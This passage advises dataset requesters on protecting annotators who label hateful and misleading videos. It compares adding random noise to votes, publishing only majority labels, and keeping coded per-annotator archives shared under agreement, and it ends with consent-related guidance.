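If researchers randomly reverse 20% of the votes before publishing them, and 38% of the published votes are "hateful", they can estimate that 30% of the original votes were "hateful". Unlike publishing a majority label, this protects an annotator even from someone who knows both of the other votes on a video. The protection weakens when she has labelled many similar videos, because her real answers still outnumber the reversed ones.

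With noise added to the votes, the requester would need about three times as many to estimate a 30% share as precisely as before, so annotators would have to watch about three times as much hateful material to protect their privacy. Noise also makes the labels of individual videos less reliable. If three annotators all called a video harmless, there is a 10% chance that the published votes would have a hateful majority. Adding noise is therefore a poor choice for any dataset that names uploaders or links to their videos, unless the dataset is large and publishes only totals.

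For misleading videos, publishing the final label and a vote count will usually be enough. For hateful videos, the best compromise is to keep each annotator's answers separate under a random code, with at most one or two relevant characteristics recorded in broad groups, and to share this data only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The requester should withhold the written reasons unless a later study needs them.

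The consent text should mention any such archive. Requesters who promised to publish only final labels should keep that promise unless the annotators agree to change it. Requesters who recruited on Mechanical Turk can no longer use the platform to ask for that agreement.
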